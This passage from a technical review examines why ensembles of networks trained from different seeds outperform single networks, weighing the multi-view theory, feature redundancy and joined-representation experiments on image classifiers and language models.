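The toy case makes it easy to count how quickly an ensemble covers the views. If each network learns either view with probability ½, all K networks miss a given view with probability 2^(−K). Single-view photographs make up 20% of the data, so the expected error is

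20% × 2^(−K) = 10% × 2^(1−K).

This gives 10% for one network, 5% for two and 1.25% for four. The calculation assumes that one network with the right view is enough to make the ensemble's answer correct. In the toy case, this holds for ensembles of up to nine networks, because in an ensemble of K networks that one network adds at least 1/K to the average score for the right class, while the faint view of the other class adds at most 0.1 to the score for the wrong class. In larger ensembles, about half of the networks usually have the right view anyway.

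The count above predicts that averaging ten networks would remove more than 99% of a single network's errors, but on CIFAR-100 it removed only about a sixth. Even if the theory correctly explains that sixth, most of the errors must have another cause, such as images that networks misclassify whatever their seed.

The formal result is also asymptotic, so it holds only when the number of classes, k, is large enough, and that number may be enormous. In the main version, the fainter view in a single-view input has a strength of about k^(−0.01). With 1,000 classes, that is 0.93, so the input hardly counts as single-view. The strength falls to 0.1 only when k reaches 10¹⁰⁰. The appendix also allows k^(−0.2), which falls to 0.1 at 100,000 classes. The theorems are therefore best read as proof that the mechanism is possible, since they don't predict how strong it is in a network with a hundred classes.

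### When one view is easier than the other

So far the two views have been about equally strong. The appendix of the paper also covers unequal views. With the fourth power, the network learns wheels rather than headlights if

w₁ > w₂ √(S₂/S₁),

apart from a small safety margin. Here w₁ and w₂ are the largest starting overlaps with wheels and headlights, and S₁ and S₂ are the averages of the fourth power of each view's strength over the multi-view training examples of the class. The simplified equation gives the same condition. A stronger view triggers the neuron more and also changes its weights more, which together multiply the growth rate by the fourth power of the strength.

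The condition is hard for the weaker view to meet. If headlights are consistently r times as strong as wheels, the starting overlap with wheels must be more than r² times the starting overlap with headlights. Such a difference is unlikely because each starting overlap is the largest of m random numbers, and two such maxima are usually close together. The table shows what the condition implies for a class with 100 neurons, ignoring the safety margin.

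| Strength of headlights relative to wheels | Share of seeds that learn wheels |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10% stronger | about 21% |
| 20% stronger | about 6% |
| 50% stronger | about 0.03% |

Frequency has a similar effect. A view that appears half as often as the other view needs a 41% larger starting overlap to compensate, nearly the same increase as in the 20% row.

Allen-Zhu and Li point out that random starting weights can still favor the weaker view when the other is consistently stronger. But the probability they guarantee for this shrinks as a power of the number of neurons, so an ensemble may need far more networks to cover both views than it would if the views were equally strong.

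Gradient starvation is the general effect in which a feature that the network learns quickly removes the gradient that would have taught it other features. Simplicity bias is the related tendency of training to favour simple features over complex ones that predict the labels equally well. If one view is clearly easier, these effects lead the networks from every seed to learn it and neglect the other. The networks then all lack the same feature, so a new seed or an ensemble is unlikely to recover it.

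The experiment with artificial pictures described earlier fits this prediction, because colour was easier to decode than shape in both network designs. But in the multi-view theory, the neglected view stays near its random starting level, whereas the neglected feature in the experiment was sometimes harder to decode than in an untrained network.

Allen-Zhu and Li make a similar distinction between their theory and earlier work on the learning rate. In that work, one feature was suited to memorising the examples and the other to generalising from them, and the learning rate determined which one the network learned. In their own theory, which features a network learns depends on chance because the views are nearly symmetric. The seed should therefore matter mainly for features that are about equally easy to learn. This may be why a small set of neurons recurs in almost every copy of a language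 model while most do not, though nobody has shown that the recurring neurons detect features that are easier to learn.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the proof extends easily to views that are only nearly at right angles. They chose two views per class to keep the mathematics simple. With more views, a network would learn a subset of them.

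Many small views, each important for only a few images, would fit better with Jordan's finding that errors on different images are almost independent across seeds, because they would link errors more weakly than two large views would. They would also make the theory harder to test, since any difference between two networks could then count as a missing view.

A more serious simplification in the proof is that every class has its own views and neurons. In CIFAR-10, both cars and trucks have wheels, so a real network can use one wheel feature for both classes, but has to combine it with other features to tell the two apart. Once it has learned headlights for one class, it can also easily reuse them for another. Such sharing would reduce the differences between seeds, but the proof's assumptions exclude it.

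The theory also has only one layer of learned features. In a deep network, later layers can learn only from what earlier ones pass on, so the features learned in an early layer might restrict which features many later layers can learn. As described earlier, copying the first blocks of one network into another made the neurons in the remaining blocks match much better. This suggests that the features learned in early layers affect those learned in later ones, which a theory with one layer can't describe.

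### Tests on images

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether an ensemble still helps when the data have no obvious views. They drew random inputs from a normal distribution, or from a mixture of several, and labelled them with small fixed networks. They then trained ten networks on each dataset. The ensembles were barely better than single networks, and often slightly worse. In one case, the best single network reached 68.9% accuracy and the best ensemble 69.0%. Comparing against the best single network understates the gain a little, but a gain like the one on CIFAR-100 would still have been obvious.

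The result shows that training from different seeds doesn't guarantee a better ensemble, and that the structure of the data matters. It doesn't show which structure matters, because photographs differ from random inputs in many ways besides having several views of each object.

A second experiment tested for multiple views in CIFAR-100. Allen-Zhu and Li took a trained image classifier, froze its early blocks, and used their output as the input for new networks. Each channel of this output is the activation of one filter across the image. The table shows the results for a version with 64 channels.

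| Input to each new network | Mean accuracy of single networks | Accuracy of their ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 channels | 76.1% | 79.6% |
| A different eighth of the channels for each network | 69.2% | 78.2% |
| The same 8 averages of 8 channels for every network | 68.9% | 72.9% |

A network with only an eighth of the channels still classified most images correctly, so different parts of the representation can identify the same class. This is good evidence for multiple views in the broad sense. In the second row, each network received different channels, so the ensemble had access to all 64 by design. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than Allen-Zhu and Li take it to be that ensembles collect views which single networks miss. In the third row, where the networks received identical inputs and differed only in their seeds, averaging gained only 4 points, compared with 9 in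 the second row. The experiment is clearer evidence that several views exist than that networks with different seeds learn different ones.

In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) tested a less direct prediction of the multi-view theory. In self-distillation, a new network learns from the true labels and from the outputs of an earlier network of the same design. According to the theory, the new network should learn the earlier network's views as well as some of its own. Pham and colleagues reasoned that repeating the procedure should therefore keep adding views and raising accuracy. In one setting on CIFAR-10, accuracy went from 95.57% to 95.80% after one round, then to 95.58% and 95.62% after the second and third. Accuracy fluctuated similarly in most of their settings, and they concluded that the theory may not be enough to explain self-distillation.

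The objection has some merit, but the test is weak. With two views per class, each round should halve the number of missing views, and therefore the gain. If the first round adds 0.23 points, the next two should add about 0.12 and 0.06. The standard deviations in this setting were between 0.05 and 0.15 points, with three runs at each stage, so gains this small could easily go undetected. In one setting with stronger augmentation, accuracy did rise in every round, from 97.15% to 97.24%, 97.39% and 97.44%. Allen-Zhu and Li had also reported that repeated self-distillation brings very small further gains.

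None of these experiments checked whether a particular network lacked a particular view. A direct test would use pictures with two known features that are equally easy to learn, train many networks that differ only in their seed, and probe each network for both features. The theory predicts that about half of the networks will represent one feature well and the rest will represent the other. A probe for the feature that a network did not learn should do no better than it would on an untrained network. If most networks represented both features well, the theory would be wrong for that design, even if averaging their outputs still helped.

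Comparisons of real image classifiers have so far found weaker differences than the toy case describes. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues paired two ImageNet classifiers with different seeds, the second seemed to add little, and neither specialised. This suggests that ImageNet classifiers rarely differ in the large views they learn, though it doesn't refute the theory, which concerns rare examples.

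### Can the theory extend to language models?

Predicting the next word differs from classifying photographs in two relevant ways. Several next words are often possible, so the network never becomes certain, and many language models see each piece of text only once or a few times.

Uncertainty about the next word doesn't by itself prevent gradient starvation. Suppose the next word is "bank" in 40% of contexts of a certain kind, and either of two features is enough to identify a context of this kind. Once the network uses the first feature to give "bank" a probability of 40%, its errors push that probability up when the next word is "bank" and down when it isn't. These pushes cancel on average, so they no longer lead the network to learn the second feature. Only contexts where the first feature is missing still push the network to learn the second.

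Memorisation is the bigger difference. In the multi-view theory, the network memorises the leftover examples, which removes the remaining training signal for learning the missing view. Memorising them this way requires repeated examples. If a model sees only new text, memorising one passage doesn't prevent an error on the next, and the training data keeps supplying contexts that require the second feature, so the model should eventually learn it. The theory therefore seems to predict larger differences between seeds when training repeats a small dataset many times than when it uses fresh text throughout. Fehlauer and colleagues found that similarity between seeds slowly returned late in training, which would fit this prediction but could have other causes.

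*Pre-training under infinite compute* compared ensembles with larger single models, training them on many passes over the same 200 million tokens. The multi-view theory is most likely to apply to models trained this way. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than 3.43, the estimated loss of an infinitely large single model. The paper cites the theory as a possible explanation.

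Training ten models jointly, using the loss of their combined output, improved on a single model by only 0.02. The theory predicts this failure. In the formal setting, the sum of ten networks is one network with ten times as many neurons, and the first theorem still applies as long as this larger network has no more than k neurons per class. Once any one of the ten has learned to recognise an example, the shared loss on that example is low, and the other nine have little left to learn from the example. Separate training avoids this because each network is trained to reduce its own loss.

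Second, the networks that made the best large ensembles were not the ones that performed best alone. In nearly every setting, large ensembles did best when the team doubled the number of epochs and halved the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. This lowered the estimated loss of an infinitely large ensemble from 3.34 to 3.27. The team suggested that more overfitting might help each model learn different views. This is a guess, because the team measured only losses and didn't check whether the models had learned different features.

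### Starting weights or data order?

In the theorems, the only randomness in training comes from the starting weights. Every step uses the gradient over the entire training set, so the order of the data has no effect. Two networks with the same starting weights would end up identical, and averaging them would be no better than using one.

Language models behave differently. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, varying either the starting weights or the data order alone gave most of the gain from averaging, and varying the data order gave more than varying the starting weights. Each model repeated a single random order in every epoch, so one reshuffling per model was enough to get most of the gain.

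The team also measured how much the loss of single models varied across five runs per condition. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add, giving a standard deviation of about 0.0105. The measured 0.0082 is lower, which suggests that changing one source is enough to produce most of the variation. But a standard deviation estimated from five runs is typically off by about a third, so these differences are too small to rank the conditions.

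The earlier results for image classifiers don't establish one either, since Fort and colleagues' findings conflict with Jordan's. The balance probably depends on the task, the learning rate and the length of training.

The multi-view theory can include data order, but the effect should be small. In the simplified equation, wheels would have to appear about 23% more often in the first stage to make up for a starting overlap 10% smaller. Such an imbalance is unlikely unless the choice depends on very few examples. Among 100 random car photographs from the toy case, about 90 show wheels, with a standard deviation of 3. Data order would therefore reverse the choice only for classes in which the two views start with nearly equal overlaps, and networks with the same starting weights should mostly learn the same views.

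The effects of very small disturbances are even harder for the multi-view theory to explain. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites Summers and Dinneen (2021), along with Jordan, for the finding that a small amount of instability is enough to cause most of the variation in the final loss. In Jordan's experiment, a tiny change to a single weight had almost the same effect as a new seed. Under the multi-view theory, this change would affect which view the network learns only where two views were almost exactly tied, so nearly all the views and predictions would stay the same.

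The starting weights therefore probably don't determine in advance which features a network learns, at least in long training runs of ordinary networks. The other half of the theory could still be right. If several features are about equally useful and an early lead reinforces itself, a small difference in the starting weights, the data order or rounding could determine which of them the network learns, once training has amplified it.

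## When is a feature redundant?

A feature is redundant if adding it to the other available features does not lower the best achievable loss. For example, if a network recognizes cars by their wheels, and every car it will classify shows its wheels, a headlight feature would not improve its answers. Whether a feature is redundant therefore depends on the data as well as on the other features.

Researchers use "redundancy" for three different situations. Redundancy in the data means that several views are each enough to identify a class. Redundancy within a network means that many neurons carry the same information. Redundancy between networks means that a second network adds nothing to what one can read from the first.

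A feature that is redundant on the training data may still be useful on other data. Suppose every training photograph of a car shows both wheels and headlights, and a network devotes a thousand neurons to wheels and none to headlights. The data are redundant because either feature is enough to identify a car, and the network is redundant because it could manage with one of the thousand neurons. A second network that has learned headlights adds nothing on these photographs, but it adds a great deal on photographs of cars that face the camera, where the wheels may be hard to see.

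### A definition based on the best linear classifier

Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, give redundancy between networks an exact form. Let Φ be a representation, that is, a set of features. For inputs x and labels y from a distribution P, define

C(Φ) = min over w of E[ℓ(w·Φ(x), y)],

where w·Φ(x) is a weighted sum of the features, ℓ is the loss and E is the average over P. C(Φ) is the lowest loss that any linear classifier can reach with these features.

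Adding features never raises this number, because the classifier can give the new ones zero weight. So C(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) ≤ C(Φ₂), where Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂ is the joined representation. If the joined loss is strictly lower, Φ₁ contains information that Φ₂ lacks. If the two are equal, Φ₂ contains all the information in Φ₁. "Information" here means only what a linear classifier can use to predict the label. Two representations carry equivalent information if

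C(Φ₁) = C(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) = C(Φ₂).

The middle term makes this condition stricter than equal performance. In the toy case with 80% multi-view photographs, a wheel network and a headlight network have the same loss, but joining them lowers the loss, so they do not carry equivalent information.

Zhang and Bottou then consider an ideal case in which the network is large enough for any set of features and training reaches the lowest possible loss on the whole distribution, not just the training set. They prove that any two solutions then carry equivalent information. The joined representation can't do worse than Φ₁, and it can't do better because Φ₁ already has the lowest loss of any representation, including the joined one.

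Another theorem covers averaging. If f₁ and f₂ are the best classifiers on two equivalent representations, each is also a best classifier on the joined representation. The usual losses are convex, which means that the loss of an average is never higher than the average of the losses:

ℓ(λf₁ + (1 − λ)f₂) ≤ λℓ(f₁) + (1 − λ)ℓ(f₂), for λ between 0 and 1.

The averaged classifier therefore does no worse than f₁ and f₂, and it can't do better because they are already optimal. Ensembling ideal networks would not improve performance on the training distribution, even if one network had learned to detect wheels and another headlights.

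Ensembling does improve the performance of real networks, so the individual networks fall short of the ideal. They learn from a finite training set, so training can't directly minimise error on the whole distribution. Multi-view theory describes one way they could fall short. Once a network has memorised the few training cars without visible wheels, a headlight feature is redundant on the training examples, though it would still help with new photographs.

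### What happens when the data change

Both theorems hold for a single distribution. The table shows how the best losses change with the photographs. The wheel and headlight features are each 1 if that part is visible and 0 otherwise. Half of the photographs show cars, and the other half show neither wheels nor headlights, except in the last row. A loss of 0.69 is no better than guessing, and a classifier approaches a loss of 0 as its weights grow.

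| Photographs | Wheels only | Headlights only | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every car shows both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% of cars show both, 10% only wheels, 10% only headlights | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Every car faces the camera and hides its wheels | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Every car is side-on and hides its headlights | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Cars showing both, and bicycles without lights | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

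A network trained on cars that show both features can reach the lowest possible loss with wheels alone. If it is then shown only cars that face the camera, with their wheels hidden, it can only guess, and the other feature, which was redundant in training, is the only useful one. A new task can also make the redundant feature necessary. Wheels were enough to tell cars from everything else in the training data, but they don't help to tell cars from bicycles.

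Representations that carry equivalent information about the training data may therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for other data. If so, joining networks from different seeds should help more on new datasets than on the one they were trained on, which can be tested.

### Joining separately trained networks

Zhang and Bottou trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They froze the copies, joined the activations of their last hidden layers and trained linear probes on the result for ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist, a dataset of photographs of plant and animal species. For comparison, they also trained wider single networks, and networks made by joining two or four ResNet-50s before training. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

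| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.58 | 37.91 | 73.23 | 90.57 |
| One network, twice as wide | 93.9 | 77.58 | 37.34 | 72.65 | 90.86 |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 | 78.46 | 38.71 | 74.81 | 92.13 |
| Two, trained jointly | 47 | 75.03 | 39.34 | 74.36 | 90.94 |
| Four, trained jointly | 94 | 75.62 | 41.89 | 74.06 | 90.61 |
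| Two, trained separately | 47 | 77.57 | 43.26 | 76.10 | 91.86 |
| Four, trained separately | 94 | 78.15 | 46.55 | 78.19 | 93.09 |
| Ten, trained separately | 235 | 78.36 | 49.65 | 79.61 | 93.75 |

Joining ten networks added 2.8 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet and 11.7 on iNaturalist. The gap is partly because iNaturalist is harder and leaves more room for improvement. As a share of the single network's errors, the gain was 11% on ImageNet, 19% on iNaturalist, 24% on CIFAR-100 and 34% on CIFAR-10. So the prediction still holds, but the difference is smaller than the raw points suggest. The ImageNet gain also levelled off sooner. Going from four networks to ten added 0.2 points on ImageNet and 3.1 on iNaturalist.

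This helps explain why Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that a second seed added little. They used ImageNet to test the networks that differed only in their seed, and features that are redundant for ImageNet can't improve accuracy there, even if they would be useful on other data. When they combined networks trained by different methods and tested them on Pascal VOC, another set of photographs, accuracy reached 91.4%, compared with 90.7% for the best single network.

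Joining networks also gives the probe more inputs, but the network that is four times as wide controls for most of this. Its last hidden layer is as wide as those of four ResNet-50s combined, and it has four times their total number of parameters. It did slightly better than the four joined networks on ImageNet but almost eight points worse on iNaturalist, where it barely beat an ordinary ResNet-50. No single network in the comparison is as wide as ten joined ones.

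The jointly trained networks are an even closer control, because they have the same design as the four separately trained ResNet-50s. They scored 41.89% on iNaturalist, compared with 46.55% for separate training. To see why, Zhang and Bottou trained a linear classifier on each of the four jointly trained parts. One part classified 74.33% of the ImageNet training images correctly, and the others managed 9.25%, 0.96% and 0.40%. These three presumably learned little because the first part left them few errors to learn from.

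The results hold for more than one architecture. Joining ten copies of the deeper ResNet-152 raised accuracy from 77.89% to 80.18% on ImageNet and from 39.70% to 52.73% on iNaturalist. Joining two vision transformers also gave better results than the single networks.

In another experiment, Zhang and Bottou kept the task the same and changed only the source of the images. They trained networks to recognise tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and tested them on images from another. Single networks averaged 66.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points over five runs, so the choice of seed made a large difference at the new hospital. Classifiers that started from twenty joined networks averaged 76.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

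### What the gain from joining means

By the definition above, these gains show that networks from different seeds hold different information about the new datasets, but not that one network had missed a whole view. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and each network computes a number equal to the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single network then classifies 84% of inputs correctly. Averaging the numbers from two networks reduces the noise and raises accuracy to 92%. The second network adds information because its noise is different, even though both networks have learned the same view.

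This noise could also explain why the gains were larger on new datasets, if networks compute their features less precisely on unfamiliar images. The wide network is some evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation, since it has as many neurons to average over as four joined networks. But neurons that train together may share errors, which averaging wouldn't remove. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from distinct views like headlights and how much comes from combining noisy versions of the same views.

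The definition also allows only linear classifiers, so a feature that counts as missing may still be recoverable with more processing. Zhang and Bottou say they chose linear classifiers for ease of analysis. They also got good results with a classifier based on the angles between activations, but it differs only slightly from a linear one.

Joined networks lost almost all of their advantage when they were fine-tuned together, which means continuing to train all their weights on the new task. A single ResNet-50 fine-tuned on iNaturalist reached 64.19%, up from 37.91% with a linear probe, while ten joined networks reached 64.39%. Zhang and Bottou think fine-tuning discards the additional features. Fine-tuning the ten networks separately and then joining them gave 69.07%, compared with 66.99% for the network four times as wide. This supports separate training, but it reveals little about which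 features the networks had before fine-tuning, because each had learned new ones from iNaturalist by the time they were joined.

### Why training discards redundant features

Suppose a classifier has to separate two classes, and its other features already allow the best possible loss. The gradient for the weight on a further feature φ is

E[(p − y)φ(x)],

where p is the predicted probability of the first class and y is 1 for that class and 0 for the other. If φ is redundant and starts with zero weight, this average is zero when the other weights are at their best values. Any other value would mean that a small change in the weight could lower the loss, and φ would not be redundant. The neurons that compute φ get their own gradient through the same weight, so nothing pushes them to keep computing it.

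Weight decay, the penalty that keeps weights small, can push a network to stop computing a redundant feature. At each step, it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. Gradient updates rebuild the weights that help reduce the loss, while the others shrink toward zero.

Zhang and Bottou tested the effect of weight decay by training ResNet-18 networks with and without it on one of the two CIFAR datasets. They then froze the networks and trained a linear probe for the other dataset.

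| Training and test | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on CIFAR-10 | 91.41% | 94.89% |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, probed on CIFAR-100 | 49.68% | 29.17% |
| Trained and tested on CIFAR-100 | 70.37% | 76.78% |
| Trained on CIFAR-100, probed on CIFAR-10 | 78.87% | 75.92% |

Weight decay improved accuracy on the training task but made the representation less useful for the other task. Performance on the other task fell by about twenty points for networks trained on ten classes and by only three for those trained on a hundred. This makes sense if fewer features are redundant for a network that has to separate more classes.

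The experiment doesn't establish that fading weights were the cause. The paper's main text gives the penalty's strength as 0.0005, but the appendix gives 0.00004. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, an unused weight would halve in about 35 epochs at the higher strength but in more than 400 at the lower one, and training lasted only 200. Such networks also contain normalisation layers, which can undo the effect of shrinking all the weights uniformly.

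Zhang and Bottou saved five copies of a network during one training run with a high learning rate and joined their representations. On tasks with new classes and only a few examples of each, the joined copies did about as well as five separately trained networks and much better than the best single copy. Zhang and Bottou conclude that the network discovered diverse features and then abandoned them. The result is some evidence for this, but the weights fluctuate a lot at a high learning rate, so joining the copies may also have averaged out noise.

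Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, found a similar trade-off, although they were not looking for redundancy. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with nine training objectives, eight networks for each. Seven of the alternatives to the standard loss improved ImageNet accuracy significantly, but linear probes on the last hidden layer mostly did worse on other datasets. Cosine softmax raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.9% but lowered probe accuracy on a dataset of car models from 60.3% to 36.7%. A stronger weight penalty on the final layer alone lowered probe accuracy on the car dataset to 50.3%.

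These objectives pushed the classes further apart in the last hidden layer and reduced the differences between images of the same class. Differences between two cars are redundant if both are labeled "car", but essential for telling car models apart. The networks lost this information mostly in the last few layers. After full fine-tuning, networks trained with the standard loss and with cosine softmax both reached 91.3% on the car models. In this case, the networks had discarded the features from the layer that the probe reads but kept most of what they needed to recover them.

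Weight decay has the opposite effect on some language models. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to four billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay. Stronger weight decay generally made linear probes for sentiment and news topic more accurate, and it improved the models' results after fine-tuning. In one case, tripling the usual amount raised the loss on new text slightly, from 2.6088 to 2.6208, but still improved results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

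So weight decay does not always discard useful features. The results may differ because predicting the next word requires far more features than choosing among ten labels, so fewer of them are redundant. Both studies show that the network that performs best on its training task need not have the most useful representation for other tasks.

### Redundancy inside one network

Researchers measure redundancy within a network by removing part of a layer and testing how well the rest does. In another version of the experiment described earlier, Allen-Zhu and Li froze only the first of a network's three blocks, which had 32 channels, and gave new networks all or some of those channels. Networks trained on all 32 reached 76.09% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and networks trained on a quarter of them reached 72.47%. So any quarter of the channels contained most of what the later layers needed, though some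 quarters were better than others, since the standard deviation rose from 0.23 to 1.78 points.

Averaging eight networks gave 80.33% when each network used all the channels and 79.58% when each used a quarter of them. As in the earlier version, the ensemble still used every channel, since each quarter went to two of the eight networks.

Wider layers were more redundant. With 160 channels, keeping an eighth of them lowered the accuracy of single networks from 81.23% to 80.12%. With 16 channels, keeping a quarter of them lowered it from 70.44% to 66.70%.

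Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, removed neurons at random and trained a linear probe on those that remained. They define diffused redundancy as

DR = 1 − k/n,

where n is the number of neurons in the layer, and k is the smallest number for which randomly chosen neurons reach, on average, a set share of the full layer's accuracy. The table gives the results for a share of 90%, for networks trained on ImageNet. A value of 0.90 means that one can discard 90% of the neurons.

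| Design | Neurons in last hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A layer can be highly redundant for one task and much less redundant for another. In ResNet-50, a random 10% of the layer's neurons was enough for CIFAR-10, but distinguishing flower species took 80%. Narrower layers were also less redundant, and a ResNet-50 with only eight neurons in its last hidden layer needed nearly all of them. When accuracy dropped, most of the drop came from a few classes, perhaps because features that only a few classes need have fewer copies.

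A random set of k neurons did about as well as the k directions of greatest variance, as long as the set contained more than about a fifth of the layer. This suggests how a wide layer can hold few features. Suppose 2,048 neurons are all different weighted sums of the same 100 features. Almost any 100 of those neurons are enough to recover all the features, so the other 1,948 are redundant. A second network can still add a feature outside the 100, because none of the first network's neurons contain it.

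Nanda and colleagues also found that random weighted sums of all the neurons did significantly worse than the same number of individual neurons. Both should have worked equally well if the neurons were arbitrary mixtures of a few features, so real layers are not quite that simple.

The 90% threshold can also miss effects as large as the gain from joining networks. A probe with 73% accuracy can lose about seven points and still meet the threshold, while joining ten ResNet-50s gained 6.4 points on CIFAR-100. A layer can therefore count as half redundant on this measure even if discarding that half loses as many points as nine additional networks add.

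### Redundancy in language models

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, studied two early language models, BERT and XLNet. They grouped neurons whose activations were strongly correlated and kept one from each group. They then trained a separate classifier on the remaining neurons for each of eleven language tasks, such as tagging parts of speech and judging sentiment. They could remove 85% of the 9,984 neurons in BERT and 92% of those in XLNet without lowering average accuracy. With a stricter grouping, about 95% of the groups lay within one layer or two adjacent ones. Some of this overlap between adjacent layers arises because transformers pass the signal from early layers on to all later ones.

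Dalvi and colleagues distinguish this general redundancy from redundancy for a specific task. At least 92% of the neurons were unnecessary for a single task, but many of these were irrelevant to that task and might be essential for another.

If a network still works after some neurons are removed, the remaining neurons don't necessarily hold copies of them. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) studied embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts. Across six models and 26 tasks, randomly removing half of the numbers lowered performance by less than 10%. But the strength of the correlations between the numbers did not explain how well performance held up.

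Many of the numbers seemed to hurt performance. In one model, removing a single number improved the average classification score in 430 of 1,024 cases. Removing numbers at random therefore takes out both harmful and useful ones, and their effects partly cancel. Each effect was less than a thousandth of the score, so some numbers may have looked harmful by chance. The results were less consistent when Takeshita and colleagues shortened the representations that language models use to generate text, and performance on some tasks fell severely.

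How much of an embedding can be removed without much loss varies greatly between models. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that cutting one model's embeddings to 128 numbers, under 4% of their length, lowered its classification score by 0.8 points. Cutting an older model's embeddings to 128 numbers, an eighth of their length, lowered its score by about 13 points.

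None of these language studies joined two models that differ only in their seed. The closest evidence comes from reward models, which are language models trained to score texts as human raters would. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 of them. They performed about equally well on texts like those in their training data, but their scores diverged on other texts, as one would expect if features that were redundant in training became important there. The study compared scores rather than features, so it can't confirm this explanation. Pairs of reward models agreed substantially less if they came from language models pretrained with different seeds, which suggests that some differences arose before the models saw any human ratings.

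## Does the gain from averaging networks prove that their features differ?

A gain from averaging proves that the networks' outputs differ, but not that their features do. Networks with the same features can weight them differently, and averaging then removes part of the error. Allen-Zhu and Li nonetheless infer from the gain that the features differ.

### From a gain to different outputs, and from there to features

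The argument is that if averaging helps, the networks must give different outputs, and if their outputs differ, they must have learned different features.

The first step is safe. If every network ranks the same class first for a photograph, their average ranks it first too, so averaging can change the accuracy only where the networks disagree. For the loss of a language model, there is an exact formula. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use the term "spread" for the average loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble. If one averages the logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities, the spread of K models is

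(1/K) Σₖ D(q̄, qₖ),

where qₖ is the prediction of model k, q̄ is the ensemble's prediction, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over contexts. It is zero only if all the models give the same probabilities.

The second step fails, as a small example shows. Let u be the strength of the evidence for wheels in a photograph and v the strength of the evidence for headlights. Both vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, and the ideal score for "car" is u + v. Each network computes

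(1 + s)u + (1 − s)v,

where s is +a or −a with equal probability, depending on the seed. The average squared error is 2a² for one network and 2a²/K for an ensemble of K networks.

If a = 0.2, every network has both features but gives one of them slightly too much weight. Averaging four networks lowers the expected error from 0.08 to 0.02. If a = 1, each network has only one feature and computes either 2u or 2v. Averaging four lowers the expected error from 2 to 0.5. The ensemble removes three quarters of the error in both cases, and only a probe for the missing feature would reveal the difference. The absolute gain is larger when a feature is missing, but nobody knows how large a gain to expect from a missing feature in a real network.

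### Language models trained on repeated text

The team behind *Pre-training under infinite compute* asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens of text. It first trained single models of four sizes, from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and tuned the learning rate, the number of epochs and the weight decay for each size. The losses fitted the curve

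L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the second term vanishes, which gives the limit of 3.43 mentioned earlier.

The team then averaged the logits of several models with 300 million parameters each. One such model had a loss of 3.57. As the number of models K grew, the loss fell towards an estimated limit of 3.34, and the distance from the limit shrank roughly as 1/K. If it shrank exactly as 1/K, the loss would be

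3.34 + 0.23/K,

or 3.42 for three models, which agrees with the team's finding that three models beat the limit for single models.

This calculation gives a margin of only 0.01, but the estimated limit moved by up to 0.02 when the team repeated the fit with other seeds. The largest single model also had fewer layers than the next largest, which may have hurt its performance. Comparing models at equal total size is more reliable. On the fitted curve, a single model with 900 million parameters would have a loss of 3.49, which is 0.07 worse than averaging three models with 300 million each.

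This works only if the members are large enough. The team estimated that even an unlimited number of models with 150 million parameters would not reach 3.43. Making the members ever larger as well lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

The team offers the multi-view theory as the explanation but did not check which features the models had learned or train on data with known views. Another explanation may therefore also fit the losses.

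### A gain without feature learning

*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) offers an alternative explanation, in which averaging helps even though the models learn no features. Each model passes the input through its own fixed random matrix and trains only the weights applied to the result. All models see the same examples in the same order.

Let S be the average squared error of one model, which we can call its own error. Let C be the average product of two models' errors on the same input, which is the error they share. If eₖ is the error of model k, the squared error of the average is

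((e₁ + … + e_K)/K)².

Multiplying this out gives K terms in which a model's error meets itself and K(K − 1) terms in which the errors of two different models meet. The expected loss is therefore

(K·S + K(K − 1)·C)/K² = C + (S − C)/K.

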